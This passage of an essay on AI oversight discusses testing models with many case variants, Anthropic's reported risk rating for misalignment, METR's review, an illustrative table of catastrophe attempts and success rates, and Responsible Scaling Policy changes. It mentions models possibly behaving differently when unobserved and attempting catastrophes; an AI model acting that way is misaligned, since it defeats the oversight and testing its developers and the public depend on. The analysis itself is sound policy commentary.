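AI is easier to supervise than an official in one respect, because a tester can give the same model hundreds of versions of a case and see which details change the answer. Mitic and colleagues put 420 questions to each model at trivial cost. Nobody could test an assessor or a judge this way. Such testing would have exposed the lender's hidden preference before anyone applied for a loan. Testers can also follow Meehl and count how often a model is right when it departs from its instructions, though the count applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way when nobody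 is testing it.

### Risk thresholds for AI itself

Developers also rely on estimated risk when they decide whether a model is safe enough to use. According to ITmedia, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by *misalignment* (behaviour that goes against what people intend) from "very low" to "low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed with its conclusion.

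The reason for a low rating also matters, because very different models can receive the same rating. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophe is the chance that a model attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and that the developer's threshold is 1%.

| Model | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable and weak | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
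| Reliable and strong | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Unreliable and strong | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The first two models pass easily with the same score. But if the developer makes the first one more capable without making it more reliable, it becomes the third model, and its risk is five times the limit. The first model's low score was accurate, as was the asthma patients' low risk while they were getting intensive care, but both numbers were safe to rely on only as long as the reasons for them still applied.

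A low rating that depends on limited capabilities may not last long. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes another METR report, on AI progress at Anthropic, which estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

Anthropic has moved away from fixed conditions. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of more powerful models, dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance of safety. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new approach as flexible: Anthropic makes a "strong argument" and publishes a risk report every three to six months. He objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

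The change has some merit, because a threshold written years ago may measure the wrong thing, and a report can explain why the risk is low, while a threshold can't. But a company that is racing its competitors has a strong incentive to accept its own arguments, and a fixed condition is most useful when the people bound by it would like to ignore it. Anthropic could keep some of the benefits of both by publishing the reason for each rating and a test of whether that reason still holds. For example, if the risk is rated low because a model can't carry out a long attack without help, the rating should lapse as soon as a model can.
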